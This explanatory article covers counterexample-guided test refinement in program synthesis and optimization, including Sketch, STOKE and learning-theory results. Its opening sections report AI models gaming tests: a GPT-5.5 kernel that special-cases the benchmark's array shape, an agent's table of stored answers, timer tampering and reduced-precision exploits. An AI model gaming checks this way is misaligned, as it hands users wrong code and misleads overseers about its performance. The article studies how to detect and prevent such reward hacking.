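# Counterexample-guided refinement of test suites in program synthesis and optimization

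## Why wrong but fast programs pass their tests

Program optimization replaces a working program with a faster one that does the same job. Whether the work is done by hand, with a compiler or with a language model, it requires a quick way to reject replacements that are fast but wrong. Usually this means running both programs on a set of test inputs and comparing the results. Tests are quick to run, but they cover only a small fraction of the inputs a program may meet. Counterexample-guided refinement methods improve the tests while the search is still running. They apply a slower, stricter check to the replacements that pass, and add to the tests any input on which a replacement fails. The methods come from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, but they are also relevant to the newer practice of training language models with rewards for fast code.

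### A ReLU that returns its input

A simple example of the problem comes from *KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026), in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked seven language models to write fast GPU kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic of neural networks on graphics processors. The tasks came from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 programs in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. One task is ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number in an array with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The benchmark's test generator fills a 4,096 by 393,216 array with random numbers between 0 and 1, so none of the 1.61 billion numbers in each test array is negative.

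The program that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for this task first compares the input array's dimensions with those two figures. If they match, it returns the array unchanged; otherwise, it runs a proper ReLU kernel. The unchanged array is the correct output for the benchmark's inputs, so the program passed with a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the study.

If one cell of an array of the same shape contains −0.5, ReLU returns 0 there and GPT-5.5's program returns −0.5, an error 500 times the tolerance of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues allow. They exposed the program by multiplying the usual test inputs by −1. More tests of the original kind would never have exposed it, because the generator cannot produce a negative number. Arrays of other shapes would not have exposed it either, since the program computes ReLU correctly for those. The model did not have to guess the shape or sign of the test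 inputs, because the benchmark's prompt includes the generator's code.

### Equivalence, tests and counterexamples

Some terms make the failure easier to state. The target is the original program, here PyTorch's ReLU, and a candidate is a proposed faster replacement. Write T for the target, C for the candidate and X for the set of allowed inputs. The candidate is equivalent to the target if

$$d\big(C(x),\,T(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

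where d measures the difference between two outputs and ε is the tolerance. For programs on whole numbers ε is normally zero. Floating-point programs need some slack, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits of the sum.

A test suite is a finite set of inputs from X used to compare the two programs. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the inequality fails, and a false positive is a candidate that passes the test suite even though a counterexample exists. A verifier is any check that is stricter and slower than the test suite; a complete verifier determines whether the inequality holds for all of X. Ouyang and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide equivalence for arbitrary pairs of programs, so complete verifiers exist only for restricted kinds of code, such as short, loop-free integer arithmetic.

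Somebody has to choose the input set X, and that choice determines which candidates count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues vary the values in the test arrays but keep the shapes fixed, because a kernel built for one shape can fix its loop lengths at compile time and run faster. Under their choice of X, a program may fail on other shapes but must handle negative numbers. One borderline case is a GPT-5.5 program that computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. It fills the output with zeros beforehand and stops as soon as the product reaches exactly zero. It ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch and passed the stronger tests. Zhang and colleagues class it as a hack and write that long runs of values above 1 would break it. That explanation looks mistaken for a product taken from left to right, because the loop stops only at an exact zero, and zero times any finite number is still zero.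 The program does clearly fail on rows where an infinity or a "not a number" value follows the zero. If X excludes those rows, the program is arguably correct and a good optimization.

### Why more random tests do not help

KernelBench checks each candidate on five random inputs. Ouyang and colleagues tested that choice on 100 generated kernels and found that a hundred inputs gave the same results as five: 50 kernels passed every time, 19 returned wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned arrays of the wrong shape. They took this as a sign that five inputs strike a good balance, but the result is equally consistent with the inputs being too similar. When a generator draws every input from one narrow range, a candidate that is right on the first input is nearly always right on the hundredth, and any remaining errors occur on inputs the generator never produces.

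*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simple example. The function relu(x − 2) is zero for every x between 0 and 1, so a program that always returns zero passes any number of tests drawn from that range, though it fails at x = 3. A huge speedup is a reason to suspect this kind of error, but it doesn't prove that the program is wrong. One KernelBench problem ends with a normalization that subtracts the mean, followed by a mean, so its output is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 returned zeros for this problem and got a 71-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues dropped the problem as badly designed, but the candidate is correct by the definition above because no counterexample exists.

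A counterexample can also lie within the range of values that the tests already use. One task computes the hinge loss, an average penalty over a square table of predictions in which each column has a label of +1 or −1. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 mistakenly applied the labels to the rows. It was 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch and passed every test, because the two averages are nearly the same for over a billion independent random predictions. To expose the error, a test needs predictions that depend on the labels. Suppose half the labels are +1, and the predictions are 1 in those columns and 0 in the others. The correct loss is 0.5, but the kernel returns 1. Random sampling will practically never produce such a table, but someone who has read the kernel can easily construct one.

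False positives don't appear to be rare. Zhang and colleagues ran every kernel on the standard inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models had written a kernel that passed the standard test and failed this wider one; 26 of the 35 were single operations like ReLU. *Establishing Best Practices* reran one published collection of kernels on additional test cases and concluded that KernelBench had overstated their correctness rate by 31%. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that 39.5% of the kernels in another public collection are broken, although the system that produced them had accepted them all. The three figures measure different things. The last includes kernels that break when the shape changes, which Zhang and colleagues would not count as wrong.

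### What a speed reward does with a false positive

In a benchmark, a false positive spoils a score. In training it becomes a lesson. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over the programs it might write for a given target. Each round of training samples a batch of programs from the policy, scores every one with a reward, and shifts the model's parameters so that programs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. The next batch comes from the altered policy. In symbols, the parameters θ move along an estimate of

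$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(z) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where z is a sampled program, π<sub>θ</sub>(z) its probability, r(z) its reward and b a baseline such as the batch average. The update depends on the program's behaviour only through r(z). Whatever the reward fails to measure has no direct influence on what the policy learns.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a very simple speed reward. A program that fails to compile or fails any test earns zero, and any other program earns its speedup ratio over the original. Copying the original therefore always earns exactly 1, and the policy has to change something to earn more.

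A program can often earn more reward by reducing the amount of work it does. A ReLU kernel that does all the work must read 1.61 billion four-byte numbers and write as many back, about 12.9 gigabytes of traffic. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers, gives PyTorch's time for this task on an Nvidia H100 processor as 6.97 milliseconds and the chip's peak memory speed as 3.35 terabytes per second. At that speed the traffic alone takes 3.8 milliseconds, so a perfect kernel would be about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. (Zhang and colleagues used the newer H200, which changes the figures but not the conclusion.) If a batch contains 99 such kernels and one copy of the 374-fold shortcut, and reward is proportional to speedup, the shortcut receives about two thirds of the batch's total reward.

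Comparing a claimed speedup with the hardware's limit, as Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends, would flag the ReLU shortcut but not errors that save less work. For one task that includes a normalization step, GPT-5.5 computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula needs only one pass over the data, whereas the safer method computes the mean first and then reads the data again to compute the deviations. On inputs between 0 and 1, the kernel's error stayed below 0.0001. With the inputs tripled, it reached 0.236, because the formula subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers. Zhang and colleagues report that frontier models consistently choose this version, and attribute the choice to the saved memory pass. A speed reward would reinforce the unstable formula just as it would reinforce the ReLU shortcut, even if nobody intended to cheat.

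Reduced precision belongs to the same family. Among the agent-written kernels that *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) collected, the most common exploit, at 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate in a coarser number format than the task required and convert the result back at the end. (Other exploits tamper with the timer or replay a stored answer, and new test inputs are of little use against those.)

In each of these cases, the program is both wrong and fast because it skips something that matters only on inputs outside the tests. Optimization rewards speed as well as passing, so a wrong program that passes can score higher than a correct one, which can't happen in tasks where only passing counts. A search for speed therefore tends to favor programs that are wrong on untested inputs, and this tendency grows as the correct ways to make the program faster run out.

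Evidence from long searches is similar, with one qualification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier experiment in which agents improved GPU kernels over 100 steps. The gap between success on the agents' own speed test and success in a full training workload grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. But a kernel with correct output still counted as a failure if it brought no gain in the full workload, so the figures show search drifting towards the measured score but are weaker evidence about wrong answers. In a clearer case from the main benchmark, an agent asked to write a C compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because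 it ranked programs by the visible tests.

### The target supplies the right answers

Optimization has one large advantage over writing code from a description because it starts with a reference implementation. With only a description, somebody has to work out the expected output for every new test or build a second program to produce it. Zhao and colleagues needed a reference implementation for each of their 30 tasks, the largest about 110,000 lines long. In optimization, running the target on a new input gives the output a candidate should return. KernelBench, for example, generates random inputs and compares the candidate's outputs with the PyTorch program's, so it needs no model solutions.

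Creating a new test therefore requires only choosing an input and running the target on it once. This makes it practical to extend a test suite automatically during a search, thousands of times if necessary.

The comparison works only if the target is repeatable. Some PyTorch programs fill their layers with random weights when they start, so both programs must receive the same weights. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes three correct convolution kernels that appeared to be off by 140% until the experimenters fixed the random seed before building each program. The target also can't be used to decide which inputs are allowed, because it returns something for nearly any array, sensible or not. Zhang and colleagues had to discard two of their 1,000 combinations of problem and input type because the PyTorch program itself crashed or returned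 infinities or invalid numbers.

Correct outputs are easy to obtain, so the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs. The three transformations that Zhang and colleagues added suited the ReLU shortcut but were useless against the hinge loss kernel. They concede that a fixed set like theirs could be anticipated, and they propose having a language model read each kernel and write inputs aimed at its weakness. Program synthesis has a general procedure for this, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which adds each input that refutes a candidate program to the test suite. Finding each input requires a search by a method slower than testing, and every later candidate must also run on that input. Can a test suite that grows this way ensure that passing programs are correct when the policy that writes them earns more reward by finding what the suite has missed, and how much computation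 would that take?

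## The counterexample loop, step by step

Program synthesis starts from a specification σ(P, x), a condition that holds when the program P gives an acceptable result on the input x. The task is to find a P that makes this statement true:

$$\exists P\;\forall x\;\;\sigma(P,x)$$

In words, there is a program P such that the specification σ(P, x) holds for every input x. Abate, David and colleagues state the problem in this form in *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories*. For an optimizer, σ(P, x) means that P matches the target on x within the tolerance.

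Either half of the statement is manageable alone. If x ranges over a short list of inputs, the task is to find a program that gives the right outputs on that list. If P is fixed, the task is to find an input on which it fails or show that none exists. Handling both quantifiers together is much harder, because every candidate needs its own search through all the inputs. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) mentions simple problems with 2<sup>32</sup> inputs, others with 2<sup>128</sup>, and candidate spaces beyond 2<sup>300</sup>. Replacing "for all x" with one condition per input would produce a formula with more than four billion conditions in the smallest of these cases.

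### Two queries instead of one

CEGIS avoids the double search by alternating between two single ones:

```
E = { one random allowed input }
repeat:
    query 1: find a program P for which σ(P, x) holds for every x in E
             if there is none, stop: no correct program exists
    query 2: find an allowed input x for which σ(P, x) fails
             if there is none, stop: P is correct
    add x to E
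```

The test suite E is a finite list, and each test adds one condition to query 1, so query 1 contains no "for all" over the whole input space. Query 2 concerns a single fixed program. Both queries can therefore go to a SAT or SMT solver. A SAT solver finds values that satisfy a formula over true/false variables or establishes that none exist, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas over numbers and bit patterns. The component that answers query 2 is called the verifier. Query 1 does not strictly need a solver, and the optimizer STOKE uses random search instead.

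In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues built the loop from two SAT solvers for a language named Sketch. A Sketch programmer writes a slow, obvious reference program and a fast, incomplete one with "??" in place of the missing constants. One example isolates the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so that 10100111 gives 00001000. The reference program loops over the bits. The incomplete program is `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps the bits that are 1 in both operands. The synthesizer fills the holes with 0 and 1, giving the loop-free `~x & (x + 1)`. This is program optimization in the sense used here, with the reference program as the target.

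A counterexample makes a good next test because the candidate it refutes has passed every earlier test. Solar-Lezama points out in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* that the counterexample must therefore exercise something none of the earlier tests covered.

### Rounding down to a multiple of eight

In an example small enough to work through by hand, the target function rounds a whole number from 0 to 255 down to the nearest multiple of 8, so 29 becomes 24. Candidates have the form x AND c, where x is the input, c is an unknown mask from 0 to 255, and AND keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers. The correct mask is 248, or 11111000 in binary, which clears the last three bits.

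Suppose the suite starts with x = 0, the solver always picks the smallest mask that fits the tests, and the verifier always returns the smallest counterexample.

| Newest test | Masks that fit all tests | Candidate c | Smallest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | 16 |
| 16 | 64 | 24 | 32 |
| 32 | 32 | 56 | 64 |
| 64 | 16 | 120 | 128 |
| 128 | 8 | 248 | none |

The first test rules out no masks, since 0 AND c is 0 for every c. The solver picks c = 0, which gives a program that always returns 0. This program is right for inputs up to 7 and wrong at 8, where the target returns 8. The new test forces the fourth bit of c to be 1, so the solver picks 8, the smallest such mask. The resulting program first fails at 16, and the loop continues in the same way. Each counterexample has a single 1 in binary, so it determines only one bit of the mask.

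The input 255 would have determined the whole mask by itself. It consists of eight 1s, so 255 AND c equals c, and the target's output, 248, is the mask. Because 255 was a counterexample to the first candidate, a verifier that returned the largest counterexample would have found it. A verifier that chose at random from all counterexamples would have needed about 2.8 on average instead of five. The choice of counterexample can therefore matter a lot, but large inputs are not always informative. If the candidates had the form x OR c, 255 would give no information about c, because 255 OR c is always 255. The input 0 would determine c instead.

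Eight masks, 248 to 255, pass the final suite, and the loop ended on the right one only because the solver prefers small numbers. With the mask 255, the program returns its input unchanged. It passes all six tests because every input is a multiple of 8, and it is faster than the correct program because it does no work. A solver that preferred large masks would have tried 255, 254, 252 and 248, with the counterexamples 1, 2 and 4. It would also have found the correct program, but its test suite would accept a program that always returns 0. A CEGIS run can therefore produce a correct program and a test suite that simple incorrect programs can still pass.

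### How many rounds real problems take

Solar-Lezama and colleagues tried the 2006 system on 26 problems, covering seven kinds of small kernel at various word sizes, and then on AES, a standard cipher. The unknown part of each program is a string of bits that fills its holes. The table shows some of the results, with times measured on a 1.3 GHz Pentium 3.

| Problem | Unknown bits | Rounds | Total time |
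|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial division, 5-bit | 30 | 3 | 0.15 seconds |
| Parity, 32-bit | 45 | 24 | 55 seconds |
| Counting 1s, 16-bit | 173 | 21 | 17 minutes |
| Reversing bits, 64-bit | 522 | 59 | 99 seconds |
| CRC checksum, 32-bit, eight tables | 8,192 | 511 | 14 minutes |
| One round of AES | 32,768 | 655 | 79 minutes |

The loop took between 3 and 511 rounds across the 26 problems. It took 59 rounds for the bit-reversal program, which has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs. Solar-Lezama and colleagues observe that the number of rounds grows roughly with the number of unknown bits rather than the size of the input space.

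The number of rounds does not predict the running time well. Counting 1s took fewer rounds than reversing bits but ten times as long, with nearly all of that time spent in query 1. In another experiment on the counting problem, partial information about the shift amounts cut the time from 1,594 seconds to 22, but the number of rounds only fell from 31 to 29. For AES, the verifier was the slower part. Its last ten calls averaged 50 seconds each, compared with 5 for the earlier ones, presumably because a nearly correct program leaves few counterexamples to find.

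The unknown part of the AES program is a set of tables with 1,024 32-bit entries. Each test yields 128 bits of output, so determining tables of that size takes at least 256 tests, and 655 rounds is not far above this minimum. The finished code took 21.3 milliseconds for 50,000 encryptions, the hand-tuned version in the OpenSSL library took 19.7 milliseconds, and the specification took almost 20 seconds.

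In his 2012 paper, Solar-Lezama attributes such results to a "bounded observation hypothesis", which holds that for most sketches, some small set of inputs covers all the corner cases, so any completion that is correct on those inputs is correct on all inputs. For instance, a program that removes an element from a doubly linked list has to handle the middle of the list, the head, the tail and a list of length one, and little else can go wrong. Over 30 problems, the number of rounds rose by about one for every 15 doublings of the number of distinct candidates, with a fairly strong correlation (R² of 0.67). The one exception was a program that added two 4-bit numbers by looking up the sum in a table with every entry left blank. Each input reveals one entry, so the loop needed about as many rounds as there are inputs.

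The hypothesis thus depends on the form of the candidates. A Sketch programmer restricts them to completions of one partial program, which rules out most programs that fail only on a single unusual input.

### Why the loop stops, and when it does not

If the set of candidates H and the set of inputs X are both finite, CEGIS must end. When an input refutes a candidate, the input joins the suite E, and the candidate fails query 1 from then on. The solver therefore never proposes the same candidate twice, so the loop proposes at most |H| programs. The verifier never returns an input already in E, because the current candidate passes every test there. The loop therefore also proposes at most |X| programs, since any program that fits the tests is correct once every input is a test. The bound is the smaller of these two numbers. Solar-Lezama's paper gives the larger, but either argument alone proves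 that the loop ends. For the rounding example, the bound is 256, and the run proposed six programs.

This proof assumes that both queries always get a correct answer. If the verifier is incomplete and can miss counterexamples, the loop still ends, but the program it returns may be wrong.

When the candidate space is infinite, the loop may never end, even though each round removes a candidate. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a sketch with one integer hole of unlimited size, where bit i of the hole must equal i mod 2 for every i. For any finite list of tests, there is an integer that satisfies them all, but satisfying every possible test would require an integer with infinitely many 1s, which doesn't exist. The first query therefore always finds a candidate, the second always finds a counterexample, and the loop runs forever.

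The loop can also run forever even when a correct program exists. Suppose the inputs are all the whole numbers and the candidates are the target T together with programs T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on, where T<sub>a</sub> is wrong only on the input a. The only counterexample to T<sub>a</sub> is a, and adding it to the tests rules out no other candidate. A solver that works through T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on in order never reaches T. One remedy is to propose the shortest program that fits the tests. Only finitely many programs are shorter than a given correct one, so the loop reaches a correct program after finitely many refutations, though possibly a huge number.

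### What different counterexamples can teach

Jha and Seshia (2017), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, study how the kind of counterexample the verifier returns affects what CEGIS can learn from an infinite space of candidates. They represent a program as a set of whole numbers, each standing for one possible behaviour. The learner receives an endless stream of positive examples, which are members of the target set. After each proposal, the verifier may also return a counterexample, which is a number in the proposed set but not in the target set. The learner succeeds if it settles permanently on the target set after finitely many steps.

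An arbitrary counterexample is any such number, and a minimal one is the smallest. A constant-bounded counterexample must be below a fixed limit, as in tools that examine only executions up to a certain length. A history-bounded counterexample must be smaller than the largest positive example so far, much like looking for bugs by modifying known good runs. The table compares what a learner can identify with each kind against what it can identify with arbitrary ones.

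| Counterexamples | Learner with limited memory | Learner with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | the same | the same |
| Constant-bounded | less | less |
| History-bounded | some things more, some less | less |

The result for minimal counterexamples first appeared in a workshop version, *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014). The short proof shows how the learner can find the minimal counterexample from any counterexample n. It submits each smaller member of its proposal as a one-element set, in increasing order, and the first set the verifier refutes contains the minimal counterexample. The learner can therefore work out from arbitrary counterexamples anything it would learn from minimal ones. The theorem covers what the learner eventually identifies but not how long it takes, so it is compatible with the rounding example, where minimal counterexamples were a slow choice.

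Limits on the size of counterexamples do reduce what can be learned. Take the sets {0, 1, …, i} for every i, together with the set of all whole numbers. Positive examples alone can't identify every member of this family, because any finite run of small numbers fits both a finite set and the infinite one. With arbitrary counterexamples the learner proposes the infinite set first. If a counterexample comes back, the target is finite, and guessing "everything up to the largest example so far" is eventually right. A history-bounded verifier never returns anything here, since every number below a positive example belongs to the target. A constant-bounded one is equally useless for finite sets that extend past its limit. (Jha and Seshia's own examples leave out an infinite set of this kind. The gap in their argument is that positive examples alone would then identify the target; adding the set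 repairs it.)

The surprising entry in the table is the advantage of history-bounded counterexamples for a learner that can't store all its examples. These counterexamples act as an indirect form of memory. The learner proposes a set containing one number already found to be outside the target. The verifier refutes this set only if an earlier positive example was larger than that number, so its answer gives information about examples the learner has discarded. By varying the number, the learner can work out how large those examples were, and by testing smaller numbers it can recover them. A learner with unlimited memory doesn't need this, so for it history-bounded counterexamples are only a disadvantage.

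A suite that keeps every counterexample corresponds to unlimited memory. With such a suite, restricting the counterexample search to small inputs saves time but lets candidates that fail only on larger inputs survive.

### How fast the candidates disappear

*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) uses a simple argument about speed for a finite class H. Say the learner proposes h, the target is t, and x is an input on which they differ. Every surviving candidate disagrees with h or t on x, so the fraction that disagrees with h and the fraction that disagrees with t add up to at least 1. The counterexample removes the candidates that disagree with t. If h and t are both random draws from the survivors, each is equally likely to be in either role, so a counterexample removes at least half of the survivors on average. The expected number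 of counterexamples is about log<sub>2</sub>|H|, or 8 for the 256 masks.

The argument requires only that swapping h and t would not affect the choice of x. Random and minimal counterexamples both meet this condition, and *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) groups them under the term "symmetric counterexample generators".

The other requirement, a randomly drawn proposal, matters just as much. Abate and colleagues describe a target that is negative for x below 334,455 and zero from there on. The solver only has to find the threshold. It proposes 0, and the verifier returns x = 0. It proposes 1, the verifier returns x = 1, and so on through 334,455 wrong proposals, with each counterexample removing one candidate. A solver that proposed the middle of the surviving range would halve it every time, whichever counterexample came back, and would finish in about 32 rounds for 32-bit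 numbers.

Abate and colleagues' remedy is to return more than a single input. Their system replaces the constants in a refuted candidate with variables and passes the result to a second solver. If some values of the variables give a correct program, the search ends; otherwise, the system excludes every program of that shape. In the threshold problem, the first candidate f(x) = 0 becomes f(x) = v. No v is both negative and zero, so one step eliminates all constant functions.

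According to *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023), when counterexamples are random, no single bound on the expected number of queries covers all targets in an infinite class. If the target is also random, a bound exists that depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes on a class in the worst case.

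### The fewest tests that would do

How small could a test suite be if someone who knew the target chose the tests? Learning theory measures this with the teaching dimension. For a class 𝒞 of candidates,

$$TD(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\; \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |\tau|,$$

where 𝒯(c) contains every list of input-output examples that fits c and no other member of the class. The formula takes the shortest such list for each program and then the program for which that list is longest. The class of masks has teaching dimension 1, because the input 255 identifies any mask. For the threshold programs it is 2: the inputs 334,454 and 334,455 together leave only one threshold, which makes 334,455 counterexamples look extravagant.

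Jha and Seshia prove that the number of examples CEGIS needs is at least the teaching dimension. Their proof assumes that the examples alone must single out the target, but in the loop above the verifier can accept a correct guess before they do. This can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If the target T and the programs T<sub>a</sub> above have a finite number of inputs, a suite that singles out T must contain every input, because each T<sub>a</sub> is wrong on only one. With a complete verifier, a solver that starts by proposing T needs at most one counterexample. If T is right, the loop stops, and if the true target is some T<sub>a</sub>, the counterexample is a.

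The teaching dimension is therefore best read as the size a test suite must reach before it can replace the verifier. Jha and Seshia quote an upper bound of |𝒞| − 1, which the class just described reaches. That class also resembles unrestricted code, because a language model can write a special case for any input. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, for example, had one for a particular array shape. If every such program counts as a candidate, no suite smaller than the full set of inputs can identify the target. A smaller suite can work only if the policy writes programs from a far narrower class.

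Finding the smallest suite that refutes all the wrong candidates is also hard. Each test refutes some of them, and Jha and Seshia show that the problem is equivalent to the set cover problem and therefore NP-hard.

### Choosing representative tests

The usual shortcut for set cover is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the test that refutes the most surviving candidates. In *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis*, Pu, Miranda and colleagues (2017) adapt it to a setting where the list of existing input-output examples is too long for the solver to handle in full. They call a subset representative if every candidate that fits the subset also fits the whole list. In the rounding example, neither of the suites left behind is representative of the 256 inputs, but the single test 255 is.

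Counting the surviving candidates exactly is usually impractical. Pu and colleagues show that if all candidates are equally likely, the example that leaves the fewest survivors is the one whose output has the lowest probability given the examples already chosen. They train a neural network to estimate that probability and keep adding the least probable example until no output in the list is improbable. With exact counts, the greedy method is guaranteed to use fewer than 270 examples when the best possible subset has 20 and there are a million wrong candidates.

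The first experiment asks for an ordering of ten elements that agrees with a list of pairwise comparisons. This problem is a good test of the method because its smallest representative subset is easy to compute. Over 500 lists, the network's subsets were about twice the smallest possible size, and 85% of them were representative. Random subsets containing 80% of the comparisons were representative only 30% of the time, and the subsets that CEGIS built were never representative. CEGIS still returned orderings that agreed with the full list, because it guessed orderings that the chosen comparisons did not require and its checker confirmed that they were correct.

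Unrepresentative tests can also slow the solver. Pu and colleagues compare the effect to a Sudoku puzzle, which is hardest in the middle, when there are enough numbers to constrain the grid but too few to make the next step obvious. In 400 tasks of inferring a six-state automaton from 1,000 accepted and rejected strings, plain CEGIS used very few examples but took far longer than a solver given all 1,000.

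The order of the counterexamples also mattered. In 250 tasks of recovering a drawing program from a 32 by 32 pixel image, CEGIS did well when the checker returned the wrong pixel nearest the top left, which tends to lie on the edge of a shape. It did worse when the checker chose wrong pixels at random or in an arbitrary fixed order. The method with the best average time started CEGIS with a representative subset, then used the checker to find whatever the network had missed.

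## STOKE: tests inside the search, a prover outside it

Sketch needed a programmer to supply most of the fast program. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) dropped that requirement by answering query 1 with random search. Its tool, STOKE, is a superoptimizer, a program that looks for the fastest equivalent of a short piece of machine code. STOKE works on x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop and server processors. That set has nearly 400 instructions, some in ten variants.

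The first superoptimizer, which Massalin published in 1987, listed instruction sequences in order of length and returned the first one that agreed with the target on a set of tests. It did not prove the result correct, and it reached 12 instructions only when restricted to 10 to 15 instruction types. STOKE uses tests to find candidates and a prover to accept them. In its main example, a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL library, STOKE replaced 116 lines of unoptimized compiler output with 11 instructions. These ran 1.6 times as fast as the fully optimized output of the compiler gcc and slightly faster than the library's handwritten assembly. The optimized gcc output does four narrow multiplications and adds the results, whereas STOKE's version does a single wide one.

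### A random walk over machine code

A STOKE candidate is a list of 50 slots, each of which contains an instruction or nothing. At every step the program proposes one random change. About half the time it replaces an operand, such as the register an instruction reads. Otherwise it changes an instruction's type, swaps two instructions, or replaces a whole instruction, possibly with an empty slot. It then computes the cost of the altered candidate,

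$$c(C) = eq(C) + H(C),$$

where eq(C) measures incorrectness and is zero only if C is equivalent to the target, and H(C) estimates the running time by adding up the average latencies of the instructions. STOKE moves from the current candidate C to the altered one C* with probability

$$\min\big(1,\; e^{-\beta\,(c(C^*) - c(C))}\big).$$

It always accepts an improvement. With the published setting β = 0.1, it accepts a change that adds 10 to the cost 37% of the time, and one that adds 50 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from candidates that no single change can improve. The method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which in the long run visits low-cost candidates more often than high-cost ones. (The paper prints a ratio of costs in the exponent and gives the running-time term the opposite sign. Both look like slips, since its formula for stopping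 tests early uses the difference, and a search that minimized the printed cost would prefer slow programs.)

The search runs in two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed. The optimization phase starts from the target or from equivalent programs that synthesis found, and its cost function measures both correctness and speed. Schkufza and colleagues introduced the split because an early version rarely matched expert code. To get from compiled code to a different algorithm in small steps, the search would have to build the new code next to the old code, and the cost would keep rising until it deleted the old code at the end.

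### Half a million tests or a hundred proofs

STOKE's random search needs a huge number of attempts, and a prover is far too slow to compute eq(C) for all of them. On the paper's benchmarks, the prover managed well under 100 answers per second, while STOKE's emulator ran just under 500,000 tests per second. In the time of one proof, STOKE can run about 5,000 tests, enough to try more than 150 candidates on 32 inputs each. The prover would also score each candidate only as 0 for "equivalent" or 1 for "not equivalent", which would give the search no sign of whether it was getting closer.

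STOKE therefore computes a second measure from the test suite E:

$$eq'(C, E) = \sum_{x \in E} \big[\,\mathrm{reg}(C,x) + \mathrm{mem}(C,x) + \mathrm{err}(C,x)\,\big].$$

The first two terms count the bits that differ between the candidate's output and the target's, in the registers and in the memory that later code will read. If the target rounds 29 down to 24 and the candidate returns 29, the outputs are 11101 and 11000 in binary, so the penalty is 2. The third term adds 1 for each invalid memory access, 1 for each floating-point exception and 2 for each read of an undefined register or memory location. STOKE also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong register, with an added penalty of 3. Without this credit, synthesis of the multiplication routine did hardly better than a purely random search in the same time.

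The two measures combine into one rule:

$$eq^*(C, E) = \begin{cases} eq(C) & \text{if } eq'(C, E) = 0,\\ eq'(C, E) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

STOKE calls the prover only when a candidate has no wrong bits and no faults on any test. If the prover refutes the candidate, the candidate gets a correctness cost of 1, the same as for a single wrong bit.

STOKE can reject bad candidates without running the full test suite. Before running any tests, it draws the random number that will decide acceptance and works out the highest cost it could accept. If the current cost is 20 and the draw is 0.5, the limit is 20 + ln(2)/0.1, or about 27, and testing can stop as soon as the running total passes that. On the multiplication routine, this nearly tripled the throughput, to a peak of more than 50,000 candidates per second. It also means that a larger test suite slows the search less than its size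 suggests, because only candidates that are right or nearly right have to run on all of it.

A cost function that adds the number of wrong bits to running time can rank a wrong program above a correct one. The tutorial in the tool's documentation, *STOKE*, shows a run in which the lowest-cost candidate so far is wrong and has a cost of 9, while the lowest-cost candidate that passes the tests has a cost of 15. Schkufza and colleagues deliberately allow this so the search can pass through incorrect programs to reach correct ones. This doesn't harm the result, because STOKE only returns candidates whose correctness cost is zero. A training reward based on the same sum would be higher for the wrong program.

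### From a refuted candidate to a new test

By default, STOKE starts with 32 tests. It fills the target's inputs with random bits unless the user specifies a range. The user must specify one for any input that serves as a memory address. STOKE then runs the target and records the registers and memory before and after.

The *STOKE* tutorial gives an example of a refinement. The target counts the 1s in a 64-bit number with a loop that adds the lowest bit to a total and shifts the number right until the number is zero. The processor can do this with one instruction, `popcntq`. A narrower version, `popcntl`, counts the 1s in only the lower 32 bits. Suppose the tests are recorded from a program that calls the function on every integer from 0 up to ten million. None of these numbers has a 1 in its upper 32 bits, so a candidate that uses `popcntl` passes every test.

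The tutorial uses 8 of its 1,024 recorded tests during the search and keeps the other 1,016 for a final check. If all 1,024 tests come from the same small numbers, the wrong candidate also passes the final check. The tutorial's program includes larger numbers for this reason. Random 64-bit inputs would have exposed the mistake at once, since the upper half of such a number has only about a one in four billion chance of being all zeros.

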